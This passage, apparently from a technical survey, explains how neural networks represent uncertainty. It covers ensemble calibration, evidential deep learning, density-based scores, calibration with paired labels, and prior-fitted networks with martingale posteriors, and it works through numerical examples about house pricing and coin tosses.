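The limit matters for very unfamiliar inputs. With $T = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the temperature stays between 1 and 3, so a score of 2.20 becomes a probability between 0.68 and 0.90. A house with that score could not get a probability below 0.68, even if it were unlike anything in the data. The method also depends on the density measure, so it would give the same temperature to two groups that are equally familiar but differ in accuracy.

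### Calibrating the two uncertainties of an ensemble

A deep ensemble offers one more signal, the disagreement between its members. Developers usually average the members' probabilities and apply one temperature to the result, which discards that signal. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, fit two constants instead. If $f_m(x)$ are the class scores from member $m$ of $M$ and $\bar f(x)$ is their average, the prediction is

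$$\bar p(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{(1 - c_2)\,\bar f(x) + c_2\, f_m(x)}{c_1}\right).$$

The constant $c_1$ is an ordinary temperature for every member and mainly adjusts the aleatoric part. The constant $c_2$ adjusts the epistemic part by moving the members' scores further apart or closer together without changing their average. A grid search for the pair with the lowest NLL on held-out data takes a few minutes on an ordinary processor.

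Two constants can be enough to calibrate the predictions for both the terraced houses and the barns. Suppose two members both give 0.90 for terraced houses, but 0.99 and 0.81 for barns. The average is 0.90 for both groups, so a single temperature applied to it cannot give them different probabilities. With $c_1 = 0.75$ and $c_2 = 3$, the probability for terraced houses becomes 0.95. The two members' probabilities for barns become almost 1 and 0.09, which average to 0.55. Both groups now have the right probability. This works because the members disagreed more about the barns and $c_2$ enlarges disagreement, so it would have had no effect if they had agreed.

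Heiss and colleagues tested JUCAL on twelve text datasets, using ensembles of fine-tuned language models. With 50 members, JUCAL had a lower average NLL on all twelve than either no calibration or a single temperature applied to the ensemble average. It cut the NLL by up to 15% and the size of prediction sets by up to 20% at equal coverage. On most datasets, five members with JUCAL also beat 50 members with a single temperature, using about a tenth of the computation. The held-out sets were fairly large. How well $c_2$ transfers to shifted data depends on whether disagreement also rises on that data.

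Applied to a single network, the method loses its second constant. The average $\bar f$ is then the same as $f_1$, so

$$\frac{(1 - c_2) f_1 + c_2 f_1}{c_1} = \frac{f_1}{c_1},$$

and only a temperature remains.

### Errors in measuring calibration

The ECE is an unreliable measure of calibration. After scaling, it was zero for the terraced houses and barns because the two errors of 0.20 fell into the same confidence group and cancelled out. It is also usually computed only for the most probable class, so the probabilities of the other classes can be wrong without affecting it.

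ECE also depends on how predictions are grouped. The standard version uses ranges of confidence of equal width, while an adaptive version puts the same number of predictions in each group. In Xie and colleagues' tests on difficult science questions, one competing method had an ECE of 3.98% with the standard version and 9.98% with the adaptive one. On easy science questions, a second method had an ECE of 2.60% with the standard version and 5.75% with the adaptive one. The ranking of methods can therefore depend on which version is used.

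Small test sets bias the ECE upwards. Suppose a perfectly calibrated judge gives 24 answers a probability of 0.75 each, and an evaluator splits them into four groups of six. Chance alone makes the share of correct answers in each group differ from 0.75, and the expected ECE is about 0.15. Afrin and Shihab tested on 24 examples with four groups, so they rely mainly on the Brier score and the NLL.

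Regressors need a different measure. Beemelmanns and colleagues compare the stated coverage of intervals with the observed coverage at every level from 0 to 100% and report the average gap. They calculate this gap for each class of object and then average across classes, so that the most common classes don't dominate. An agency could do the same for types of house.

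## Can a network with one set of weights report what it does not know?

A network with fixed weights can output an estimate of its uncertainty due to lack of knowledge, but the estimate is only as reliable as the data used to train it. Networks that output a distribution over probabilities do not learn the right width for that distribution, because a single observed label per input gives no information about it. Scores based on distance from the training data can flag unfamiliar inputs, but they do not measure how wrong a prediction may be. Two independent labels for the same input allow a network to measure its uncertainty due to lack of knowledge, with a guarantee that holds for inputs like those in the training data.

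### A distribution over probabilities

An ordinary classifier outputs one probability for each class. A second-order predictor outputs a distribution over such probabilities, which can be wider when the data provide less evidence. It needs only one pass through the network to do this. *probly* (2026) attributes the interest in these methods mostly to the amount of computation that other approaches need for their many passes or training runs.

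The best-known version is evidential deep learning, which Sensoy and co-authors introduced in 2018. The network turns each class score into a positive number called evidence, for example by taking its exponential. Adding 1 to each gives the parameters $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_K$ of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of class probabilities. If $\alpha_0$ is their sum, the probability of class $k$ has mean and variance

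$$\hat p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_0}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[p_k] = \frac{\hat p_k(1 - \hat p_k)}{\alpha_0 + 1}.$$

Suppose a network predicts whether a property will sell within a month, and it outputs $\alpha = (2, 2)$ for a windmill and $(200, 200)$ for a terraced house. The mean probability of a sale is 50% for both, but its standard deviation is 22 percentage points for the windmill and 2.5 for the terraced house. A plain softmax cannot make this distinction.

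### Why training removes the spread

Training has to teach the network when $\alpha_0$ should be large. Hayta, Laus and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning*, write out the squared-error loss of the original method, with $y_k = 1$ for the observed class and 0 for the others:

$$\sum_k (y_k - \hat p_k)^2 + \sum_k \frac{\hat p_k(1 - \hat p_k)}{\alpha_0 + 1}.$$

The left-hand sum depends only on the mean. The right-hand sum is the total variance of the Dirichlet, and it shrinks as $\alpha_0$ grows. Whether or not the windmill sells, the loss is 0.60 with $\alpha = (2, 2)$ and 0.501 with $\alpha = (200, 200)$. The network can therefore always lower its loss by keeping the mean fixed and narrowing the distribution. The cross-entropy version behaves the same way, with losses of 0.83 and 0.69 for the same two settings of $\alpha$.

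Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) proved that the best prediction is a point mass, however small the dataset, for every loss that averages a convex loss, such as squared error or the NLL, over the predicted distribution. After one sale from five adverts, the loss-minimising output for the new advertising site is complete certainty that its success rate is 20%. The method was meant to avoid the overconfidence of a point posterior over weights, but minimising its loss makes it overconfident about probabilities instead.

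Developers counter this with a penalty for moving away from the uniform distribution, multiplied by a strength $\lambda$. The penalty does widen the distribution, but $\lambda$ then decides how wide it is. Take the NLL with the penalty applied to every training example, and let $f$ be the share of "yes" labels among repeated observations of the same case. A general formula that Bengs and colleagues quote for such losses gives the minimiser as

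$$\mathrm{Beta}\left(1 + \frac{f}{\lambda},\; 1 + \frac{1-f}{\lambda}\right).$$

The Beta distribution is the two-class Dirichlet. Under a uniform prior, the Bayesian posterior after $n$ observations is $\mathrm{Beta}(1 + nf,\, 1 + n(1-f))$. The network's distribution matches this posterior only if $\lambda = 1/n$. With $\lambda = 0.01$, its uncertainty is that of a posterior based on 100 observations, regardless of the actual number. The table shows the resulting mean success rate and its standard deviation, in percentage points, for the agency's two advertising sites.

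| | New site: 1 sale from 5 adverts | Old site: 300 sales from 1,000 adverts |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian posterior, uniform prior | 28.6 ± 16.0 | 30.0 ± 1.4 |
| Evidential loss, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 20.6 ± 4.0 | 30.4 ± 4.5 |
| Evidential loss, no penalty | 20 ± 0 | 30 ± 0 |

With the penalty, the network reports slightly less uncertainty about the site with five adverts than about the site with a thousand. No single $\lambda$ suits both sites, because the right value depends on how much data each one has, which is what the network was supposed to find out. In simulations with only ten coin tosses, Bengs and colleagues obtained a point mass with a tiny $\lambda$ and an almost uniform distribution with $\lambda = 10$.

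### Why a better loss does not help

A cleverer loss might avoid these problems, but there is a general obstacle. Let $Q$ be what a forecaster really believes about the class probabilities $p$, and let $\hat Q$ be the distribution the forecaster reports. Any loss $L(\hat Q, y)$ that compares the report with one observed label has the expected value

$$\mathbb{E}_{p \sim Q}\Big[\sum_y p(y)\, L(\hat Q, y)\Big] = \sum_y \bar p(y)\, L(\hat Q, y), \qquad \bar p(y) = \mathbb{E}_{p \sim Q}[p(y)].$$

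The expected loss depends on the belief only through its average, $\bar p$. Suppose one person is sure that a coin is fair, and another is sure that it has two identical faces but does not know which. Both have $\bar p = 0.5$, so both expect the same loss from any given report. A report that is best for one is therefore best for the other, and no loss can make honesty the uniquely best policy for both. The NLL does reward honesty in this way when the report is an ordinary probability.

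Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) went further and proved that broad classes of second-order loss favour some dishonest reports over honest ones. One class favours narrow distributions, and another, which includes a popular loss for evidential regression, favours wide ones. They acknowledge that their conditions do not cover every loss. The short argument above needs no such conditions, but it rules out only losses for which the honest report is the single best one. It does not rule out a constant loss, for example, because every report then scores the same, but a network can learn nothing from such a loss.

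They trace the problem to a mismatch of levels. Checking a distribution over probabilities would require a sample of true probabilities, but the true probability for a given input is a single constant that nobody observes. They conclude that learning such a distribution has to be Bayesian and requires a prior.

### What evidential networks do in practice

Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, judge evidential networks by a standard that, unlike Bayesian beliefs, involves no prior. They imagine drawing many fresh training sets and fitting an ordinary network to each. By this standard, an evidential network should reproduce the spread of these networks' predictions for a given input.

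Jürgens and colleagues tested evidential networks on a simulated yes-or-no problem with one input feature, where the true probability lay between 0.5 and 0.9 over the training range. For training sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 examples, they trained 100 ordinary networks on resampled data and used the spread of those networks' predictions as the standard. Without a penalty, the evidential networks gave almost no spread. With a penalty weight of $\lambda = 0.01$, the spread was wider but still far from the standard, especially where there were no training data. Six values of $\lambda$ between 0 and 0.5 all left a large gap. Jürgens and colleagues also prove that for any data distribution, some choice of $\lambda$ gives the wrong spread somewhere. The proof does not rule out that another choice gives the right spread everywhere, but the simulations are evidence against it.

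Some evidential methods average the predicted distribution before applying the loss. A Dirichlet's loss then depends only on its mean, so Dirichlets with parameters $(2, 2)$ and $(200, 200)$ both have a loss of 0.69, and the data don't determine which one the network learns. In 40 training runs on the same 1,000 examples, the estimated parameters varied widely.

Evidential regression has the same defect. The network outputs four numbers, $\gamma$, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, that describe a distribution over the mean and variance of a Gaussian. The expected noise variance is $\beta/(\alpha - 1)$, and the variance of the unknown mean is $\beta/((\alpha-1)\nu)$. But the likelihood of an observed price depends on $\nu$ and $\beta$ only through $\beta(1 + \nu)/\nu$. With $\gamma$ fixed and $\alpha = 3$, the settings $\nu = 1, \beta = 2$ and $\nu = 3, \beta = 3$ give every possible price the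 same likelihood. The first gives a noise variance of 1 and an epistemic variance of 1, while the second gives 1.5 and 0.5. The data therefore determine only the total of 2, and the split depends on the penalty term in the training loss.

### Why the scores can still rank errors

Evidential networks are often good at detecting out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different source than the training data. Jürgens and colleagues explain that this task only requires the scores to rank inputs in the right order. If every stated variance were a hundred times too small, a developer who rejects the 5% of houses with the highest variance would still reject the same houses. Jürgens and colleagues suspect that the scores work as rough estimates of how common an input's features were in training, but say this needs more research.

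Much of the ranking may also come from the mean probabilities alone. Hayta and colleagues prove that the evidential loss differs from an ordinary loss on the mean by an amount that shrinks in proportion to $1/(\alpha_0 + 1)$. The networks they trained with the simpler loss to recognise spoken commands were about as accurate as evidential networks and about as good at deciding which recordings to leave unanswered. A plain softmax classifier is a special case of this simpler approach, with $\alpha_k = e^{z_k}$, where $z_k$ is the score for class $k$. Its total evidence means little, because adding the same constant to every score multiplies the evidence but leaves the probabilities and the loss unchanged.

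*An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) uses evidential learning to model users' clicks and openly treats it as a heuristic. Penalizing narrow distributions and stopping training early keep the distribution from collapsing to a point. Its width may be a useful proxy for what the model does not know, but that width depends on when training stopped.

Other methods teach the network what unfamiliar inputs look like. Prior Networks, which Malinin and Gales introduced in 2018, also output a Dirichlet distribution, but they are trained to make it flat on examples from outside the training distribution. The agency would therefore need examples of the kinds of house it wants to be warned about, and a network trained to make uncertain predictions for houseboats may still make confident ones for windmills.

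### Measuring distance from the training data

Distance and density methods measure how far an input lies from the training data, without changing the class probabilities. They usually measure this on the network's features, the outputs of its last hidden layer, because comparing raw pixels or listings directly is a poor way to judge similarity.

A simple version is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance relative to how much the features usually vary. For class $c$ with average features $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the squared distance of an input with features $h(x)$ is

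$$d_c^2 = (h(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x) - \mu_c),$$

and the score is the distance to the nearest class. Suppose that, within a class, one feature has variance 4 and another has variance 0.25, and that they are uncorrelated. A house that is 2 units from the average in the first feature has a squared distance of 1, which is ordinary. A house that is 2 units away in the second has a squared distance of 16, which is rare. Lee and co-authors proposed the method in 2018 for classifiers that are already trained, so it needs no retraining.

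Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) turns the distance into a density. Valdenegro-Toro describes the procedure:

1. Train a classifier with a constraint on its layers, explained below.
2. Run the training inputs through it and fit one Gaussian to the features of each class.
3. For a new input, compute the density of its features under the fitted Gaussians. A low density means high epistemic uncertainty.
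4. Use the entropy of the softmax for aleatoric uncertainty.

An earlier method, DUQ, uses distance in the classifier itself. It learns a central point for each class and scores an input by how close its features are to the nearest one, so a single number represents both kinds of uncertainty. Valdenegro-Toro considers DDU much easier to implement because it changes the training less.

SNGP replaces a network's last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a model whose predictive variance grows with distance from the training points. The approximation puts a Gaussian distribution over the last layer's weights and keeps the other layers' weights fixed, so SNGP is only partly a network with a single set of weights.

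### Feature collapse

All of these methods fail if the network gives an unfamiliar input the features of a familiar one. A classifier may do this because it only needs features that separate the training classes. For example, if no house in the training data has sails, the network may compute a feature from floor area and give the number of sails a weight of zero. A windmill with the floor area of a terraced house then gets the same features as a terraced house, and no density fit on those features can tell them apart. Researchers call this feature collapse, and *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) treats it as a central challenge for these methods.

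Spectral normalisation is the usual remedy. During training, the program divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, so no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. This prevents large jumps, but it does not by itself prevent collapse. For example, a layer that doubles the floor area and multiplies the number of sails by zero has a largest singular value of 2. After division, it leaves the floor area unchanged and still multiplies the number of sails by zero.

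The protection comes from combining the constraint with residual connections, which add a layer's input back to its output. If a block computes $h(x) = x + g(x)$, and $g$ stretches distances by at most a factor $c < 1$, the triangle inequality gives

$$(1 - c)\,\lVert x - x' \rVert \;\le\; \lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert \;\le\; (1 + c)\,\lVert x - x' \rVert.$$

The left-hand side guarantees that different inputs keep different features, but the guarantee weakens with depth. Ten blocks may shrink a distance by a factor of about a thousand with $c = 0.5$, and by a factor of ten billion with $c = 0.9$. Real networks rarely reach this worst case, but the theorem does not exclude it. The theorem also does not cover layers that reduce the number of features, since these must merge some inputs. Finally, it preserves distances between raw inputs, and these may have little to do with what matters for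 the prediction.

### What a density score means

A density score describes the input rather than the prediction, so it can stay the same while epistemic uncertainty about the prediction falls. In the one-weight price model, the training sales are all at $x = 1$ or $x = -1$, half at each, so $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1. A house at $x = 10$ has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 100, whether the agency has seen four sales or 400. But the variance from not knowing the weight falls from 20 with four sales to 0.25 with 400. If the straight-line model is right, enough data can make its predictions reliable even far from the training inputs.

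In this model, dividing the squared distance by the number of sales gives a value close to the correct variance. With four sales it gives 25 instead of 20, and with 400 it gives 0.25. This works because the model is linear in its features. In a deep network the features themselves are uncertain, and the last-layer variance in SNGP does not include that uncertainty.

Conversely, a density score cannot detect mistakes that the network makes on familiar inputs. The barns and terraced houses to which the network gave the same 90% probability may both be common in the training data, so both would get a high density even though the probability was wrong for both.

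The scores also have no natural scale. Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, notes that the uncertainty from such methods is unbounded or lacks theoretical justification, but can at least rank predictions coherently. A developer has to choose a threshold on held-out data, or use the density as an input to calibration, as Beemelmanns and colleagues did for their object detectors.

Aldomà and colleagues argue that the novelty of an input should count as a third kind of uncertainty, "domain uncertainty", alongside aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They want models to represent the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, which factorises into $p(x \mid D)\, p(y \mid x, D)$. The first factor indicates whether the input belongs to the domain, and the second gives the prediction if it does. Others call low density epistemic because new data from that region would raise the density.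 In practice, a separate name helps keep readers from mistaking the density score for an error bar.

### Two labels for the same input

Suppose the agency wants to predict from a photograph whether a surveyor would say a roof needs replacing. The network gives a probability of 50% to every roof in two groups. In one group, the roofs are borderline, and a surveyor is equally likely to say yes or no. In the other, half of the roofs clearly need replacing and half clearly don't, but the network cannot tell which are which. Two surveyors then judge each roof independently.

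| | Borderline roofs | Clear roofs that the network cannot tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| One surveyor says yes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both say yes | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| They disagree | 0.50 | 0 |
| Covariance of the two answers | 0 | 0.25 |

The covariance is the chance that both say yes, minus the square of the chance that a given one does. It is 0 for the borderline roofs, where the network has nothing more to learn, and 0.25 for the clear roofs, where better information would settle the answer.

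Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues train a network to predict such pairs of labels in *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024). The network can either output a probability for every combination of two labels, or predict one label and then predict the other with the first as an extra input. The loss is the ordinary NLL of the pair, and the network still uses a single fixed set of weights.

Let $p(x)$ be the true chance of a "yes" for input $x$, and let $G$ be a group of inputs to which the network gives the same prediction. Two independent labels for one input are both "yes" with probability $p(x)^2$. If the network is calibrated on pairs, its predictions match the averages over the group:

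$$P(\text{both yes}) = \mathbb{E}[p(X)^2 \mid G], \qquad P(\text{yes}) = \mathbb{E}[p(X) \mid G].$$

Subtracting the square of the second from the first gives

$$P(\text{both yes}) - P(\text{yes})^2 = \mathrm{Var}[p(X) \mid G].$$

The covariance is therefore the average squared gap between the network's probability and the true one. Johnson and colleagues call a network second-order calibrated if its estimate of this gap is correct. They prove that this is equivalent to being calibrated on pairs, for any number of classes.

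The variance $V$ also gives a bound for individual inputs. Among inputs with the same $V$, at least 95% have a true probability within $\sqrt{V/0.05}$ of the stated one. For $V = 0.0005$, that is 10 percentage points. For the clear roofs, the bound exceeds 1, so it rightly places no limit on the true probability.

When there are many possible answers, a ratio is more useful. Suppose a language model is asked for a certain digit of π, considers all ten digits equally likely, and phrases a fifth of its answers as "That is the number …". It gives "That is the number 7" a probability of 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. After it is shown that answer as a sample from one expert, it gives a probability of 0.2 that a second expert would answer the same way. The ratio of the first probability to the second is 0.1, and one minus the ratio, 90%, is the chance that the answer is false. A model that knew the digit was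 7 would give 0.2 both times, for a ratio of 1.

Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model on pairs of true statements about the digits of π. The share of false statements was usually at or below the predicted limit, and filtering by the ratio left about as few false statements as other common filters, or fewer. But some ratios were above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model. A few were around 10,000, typically when the sampled answer was malformed and unlike the training data.

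### How well it works on images

The main test used CIFAR-10H, which has labels from more than 50 people for each of the CIFAR-10 test photographs. These labels give a good estimate of the true probabilities, so each network's real error can be measured. Johnson and colleagues pretrained the networks on other images with three labels each, then used 5,000 CIFAR-10H images for training and tuning and another 5,000 for testing. In a harder version, they added classes and scrambled the middle of each picture. The "stated" column adds up the variances over all classes, and the "actual" column adds up the squared errors. A good method has nearly equal numbers in the two columns.

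| Method | Stated | Actual | Stated (harder) | Actual (harder) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, using $\hat p(1 - \hat p)$ | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.682 | 0.161 |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| SNGP | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Pair prediction | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair prediction with SNGP | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

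The ensemble predicted the same variance on both versions, although its actual error nearly tripled. SNGP underestimated its error about tenfold on the easier version. The evidential network was also less accurate than the others, so part of its gap comes from a poor fit. Pair prediction barely reduced accuracy. The ordinary network scored 93.6% with pairs and 93.9% without, and SNGP scored 94.9% either way.

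The comparison partly favours the pair method because it measures errors in predicting human labels on familiar images, which can be estimated from pairs of human labels. It does not test whether the methods detect unfamiliar images, which SNGP was designed to do. On small datasets, the pair networks sometimes overfitted and produced negative variances, which the researchers discouraged with an extra penalty.

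### Why single labels are not enough

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) uses X-rays to explain why the second label is essential. If no image appears twice and the predictor cannot tell the images in a group apart, single labels look like a run of fair coin tosses whether the images are all ambiguous or an even mixture of clear positives and clear negatives. The data have the same distribution in both cases, so any procedure must give the same answer in both, and that answer is wrong in at least one.

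Copying the single label does not solve this problem. Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?*, prove that a network trained on an input with the same label twice learns a covariance equal to the total variance. The borderline roofs would get 0.25, the same as the clear ones.

The second label can be replaced by an assumption that roofs that look alike have similar true probabilities. Similar roofs with one label each then serve as approximate repeats. Decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods rely on this assumption, and so does a Bayesian network, through its prior. The guarantee depends on the assumption. Johnson and colleagues show a simulated case in which the true probability changes too quickly for the model to follow, and both an ensemble and a Gaussian process made confident, wrong predictions there.

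Foglia and colleagues extend pair prediction to numerical outcomes, where the covariance between the paired outcomes equals the variance of the true averages within a group. Suppose two valuers price each house independently, in units of 10,000 euros, with a noise variance of 1. The network gives one price to a group of houses, but half of them are worth 2 more and half are worth 2 less. A variance head outputs 5 for this group, as it would for correctly priced houses with a noise variance of 5. The covariance between the two valuations is 4 for the mispriced houses and 0 for the correctly priced ones. The method suits laboratory work, where researchers often repeat measurements anyway.

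### More labels, and checks with held-out pairs

Two labels per input reveal the mean and variance of the true probabilities in a group, but no finer detail. Suppose that in one group the true probability is 0.25 for half of the inputs and 0.75 for the other half. In another group, it is 0.5 for three quarters of the inputs, 0 for one eighth and 1 for one eighth. Both groups have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.0625, so pairs of labels have the same distribution in both. But the mutual information is 0.13 nats in the first group and 0.17 in the second. Three labels per input would not distinguish the groups either, because both sets of probabilities are symmetric around 0.5, but four would.

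Ahdritz and colleagues generalise the idea to $k$ labels per input. A predictor is higher-order calibrated if its predicted mixture of probabilities matches the real mixture across the inputs it groups together. Its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty is then correct on average over those inputs. Calibration on $k$ labels approaches this ideal with an error proportional to $1/\sqrt{k}$, and two labels are enough when uncertainty is measured as variance. They describe a post-hoc method that leaves the classifier unchanged and learns the mixture for each group from held-out inputs with several labels. The number of examples it needs grows like the number of classes to the power $k$, so using many labels per input is practical only with few classes.

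Held-out pairs can also check any other method, including an ensemble or an evidential network. If $\hat p$ is the stated probability and $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are two independent labels, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no, then

$$\mathbb{E}[(Y_1 - \hat p)(Y_2 - \hat p) \mid x] = (p(x) - \hat p)^2,$$

because the noise in the two labels is independent and averages out. For a borderline roof with $\hat p = 0.5$, the product is 0.25 half the time and −0.25 otherwise. For a clear roof it is always 0.25. Johnson and colleagues use this product to widen a badly calibrated model's stated variances until they yield valid bounds, without assumptions about the true probabilities.

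Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, turn the check into a correction similar to Platt scaling. They fit one function to the label and another to the product $Y_1 Y_2$, both as functions of the stated mean and variance. The corrected variance is the second function minus the square of the first. Suppose an ensemble states a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.01 for certain roofs, each labeled by two held-out surveyors. If the surveyors say yes 50% of the time, and both say yes for 45% of the roofs, the corrected variance is 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.20.

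Without some smoothness, the error in estimating second-order calibration need not shrink with more pairs. Ciosek and colleagues therefore add a little random noise to the predictor's outputs. The estimation error then falls roughly like $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ pairs, so halving it takes about four times as many pairs. They prove that no method can do substantially better.

Hoarau proposes a check that needs only one label per input. A predictor is "epistemically calibrated" if, among all inputs for which it states the same distribution, the share of "yes" labels equals that distribution's mean. This is stricter than ordinary calibration. If a predictor stated a mean of 0.90 for both terraced houses and barns but a larger variance for barns, 90% of the labels would have to be "yes" in each group separately.

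However, the condition does not test the variance. Hoarau rewrites it to require that the average squared distance between the observed share $s$ and the predicted probabilities equal their variance. That average is $(s - m)^2$ plus the variance, where $m$ is the predicted mean, so the requirement holds whenever $s = m$, whatever the variance. A predictor that predicted 50% with complete certainty for the clear roofs would pass, and so would one that predicted a uniform distribution for the borderline roofs. Detecting either mistake requires repeated labels.

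### Where repeated labels exist

Repeated labels are available when people do the labelling, or when a small model learns from a large one that can answer the same question many times, but not when each outcome happens once, as with a patient's health (an example from Ahdritz and colleagues) or a house sale. The agency can ask two valuers about a house, but their agreement shows how well the network predicts valuers rather than sale prices, so the covariance will not reveal an error that all valuers share, such as overrating windmills.

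The guarantee also covers only data like the data used to calibrate the network. A pair network trained on terraced houses has not learned how two opinions on a windmill should relate. A density score may still flag the windmill as unfamiliar, unless its features have collapsed onto those of ordinary houses.

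## Can fixed weights carry doubt about a task described in the input?

The networks discussed so far stored what they learned about one task, such as pricing houses, in their weights, so fixing the weights also fixed a single estimate of the task. Developers can also train a network on many tasks and supply the data for the present task as part of its input. The network still has one fixed set of weights, but its predictions can average over all the tasks that fit those data, as a posterior predictive does. These predictions do not account for uncertainty about whether the present task resembles the training tasks.

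### Training on many tasks

Müller and co-authors introduced prior-data fitted networks in 2022. Let $\phi$ be a rule that generates data, such as the bias of a coin or a relation between floor area and price. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a rule $\phi$ from a chosen distribution $\pi$.
2. Simulate a dataset from the rule and split it into a context $D$ and some held-out queries.
3. Give the network the context and the features $x$ of a query, and let it output a distribution $q_w(y \mid x, D)$.
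4. Adjust the weights $w$ to lower the NLL of the query's true outcome.

After training, the weights stay fixed and the user supplies a real dataset as the context. Shi, Liu and Guo (2026), in *TabCUQ*, write the expected training loss as

$$C + \mathbb{E}_{D,x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\pi(\cdot \mid x, D)\,\|\,q_w(\cdot \mid x, D)\big)\Big].$$

The constant $C$ does not depend on the weights, and the divergence is zero only if the two distributions are equal, so the best possible network outputs $p_\pi$. This distribution is a posterior predictive that averages the predictions of all the rules, each weighted by its probability given the context. The average is over rules instead of weights, and the network never computes it explicitly. A real network only approximates $p_\pi$ because its size, training data and optimisation are limited.

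### Ten tosses of a coin

Suppose each training task is a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The context is the list of tosses so far, and the query is the next toss. Averaged over all coins, a particular sequence with $h$ heads and $t$ tails has probability $h!\,t!/(h+t+1)!$. Dividing the probability of that sequence followed by heads by the probability of the sequence itself gives

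$$P(\text{heads} \mid h, t) = \frac{h+1}{h+t+2}.$$

After 7 heads in 10 tosses, the ideal network gives heads a probability of 8/12, or 0.667, while the plug-in estimate is 0.7. The gap is wider with less data. After a single head, the plug-in estimate is 1 and the ideal network's is 0.667, because a third of the simulated coins that start with heads show tails next.

Trained networks can come very close to this ideal. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time, to predict which of several outcomes would come next. Their predictions were nearly identical to the exact Bayesian ones, even on 30-step sequences after training on 20-step ones. Other networks learned to choose between two slot machines with unknown payout rates, and did about as well as the optimal strategy. Thompson sampling with a point posterior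 over the weights is greedy, but these networks, once trained, explored with fixed weights.

The prediction for a single toss does not show how uncertain the network is about the coin's bias. The ideal network predicts heads with probability 0.667 after 7 heads in 10 tosses, and also after 667 heads in 1,000. The uncertainty affects how much the next toss changes the prediction. One more head raises it from 0.6667 to 0.6923 after 10 tosses, but only to 0.6670 after 1,000.

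### Simulating the missing data

Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, trace statistical uncertainty to missing observations, since anyone who had seen endless tosses of the coin would know its bias. Their procedure therefore simulates the missing tosses. It draws a toss with a 0.667 chance of heads, adds it to the context and predicts again, which gives 9/13 (0.692) after heads and 8/13 (0.615) after tails. After thousands of tosses the prediction settles on a final value. Repeating the process many times from the original ten tosses gives a distribution of final values, called the martingale posterior.

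For the coin, the process is the same as drawing from an urn with 8 red and 4 white balls and returning each ball with another of its colour. The long-run share of red balls follows a Beta(8, 4) distribution, which is also the ordinary posterior for a coin with a uniform prior. Its mean is 0.667 and its standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{8 \times 4}{12^2 \times 13}} \approx 0.13.$$

A 95% interval runs from 0.39 to 0.89. For the coin with 667 heads in 1,000 tosses, the standard deviation is 0.015. The simulation must run long enough for the variance to approach its final value. After $N$ simulated tosses, the variance is $N/(N+12)$ of that value, so 12 tosses give half of it and 1,000 give 99%.

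The same variance can be calculated from the network's predictions for two tosses. The network gives two heads in a row a probability of 8/12 × 9/13, or 0.462. Subtracting 0.667², the squared probability of heads on one toss, leaves a variance of 0.017, or a standard deviation of 0.13. This variance is the covariance between the two tosses, the same quantity that paired labels gave for the surveyors' roofs. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesible?*, note that simulated sequences can identify the distribution of the coin's bias, but one-step predictions cannot.

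Doob proved in 1949 that the simulated limits follow the ordinary posterior when the predictions are exactly Bayesian. Fong and colleagues illustrated this with ten draws from a bell curve of unknown mean. They extended the ten draws with 1,000 simulated ones, repeated this many times, and found that the distribution of the resulting means closely matched the exact posterior. Their method also works with predictions that do not come from an explicit prior and likelihood, so it can be applied to neural networks.

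### When the predictions do not form a martingale

A martingale is a sequence whose expected next value equals its present value. The ideal coin predictions satisfy this, since 0.667 × 0.692 + 0.333 × 0.615 = 0.667. In general, if $P_i(A)$ is the predicted probability of an event $A$ after $i$ observations $Z_1, \dots, Z_i$, the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}[P_{i+1}(A) \mid Z_1, \dots, Z_i] = P_i(A).$$

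It guarantees that the simulated predictions settle on a limit. Bayesian predictions satisfy it whenever the order of the observations carries no information.

A trained network may violate the martingale property, which requires its current prediction to equal the average of its possible predictions after the next toss, weighted by the probabilities it gives to heads and tails. Suppose a network's prediction of 0.667 for heads rises to 0.74 after heads and falls to 0.60 after tails. The weighted average is 0.693, so simulating its own tosses makes the network more confident of heads on average. Falck and colleagues call such shifts "introspective hallucinations". If the drift continues, the predictions settle on values centred in the wrong place, or they may never settle. The forecast for a given toss can also depend on how many other missing tosses the user simulates first.

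The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Ng, Fong and colleagues (2026) point out in *TabMGP* that the method needs only some random limit, and they check for one by seeing whether the simulated results stop changing.

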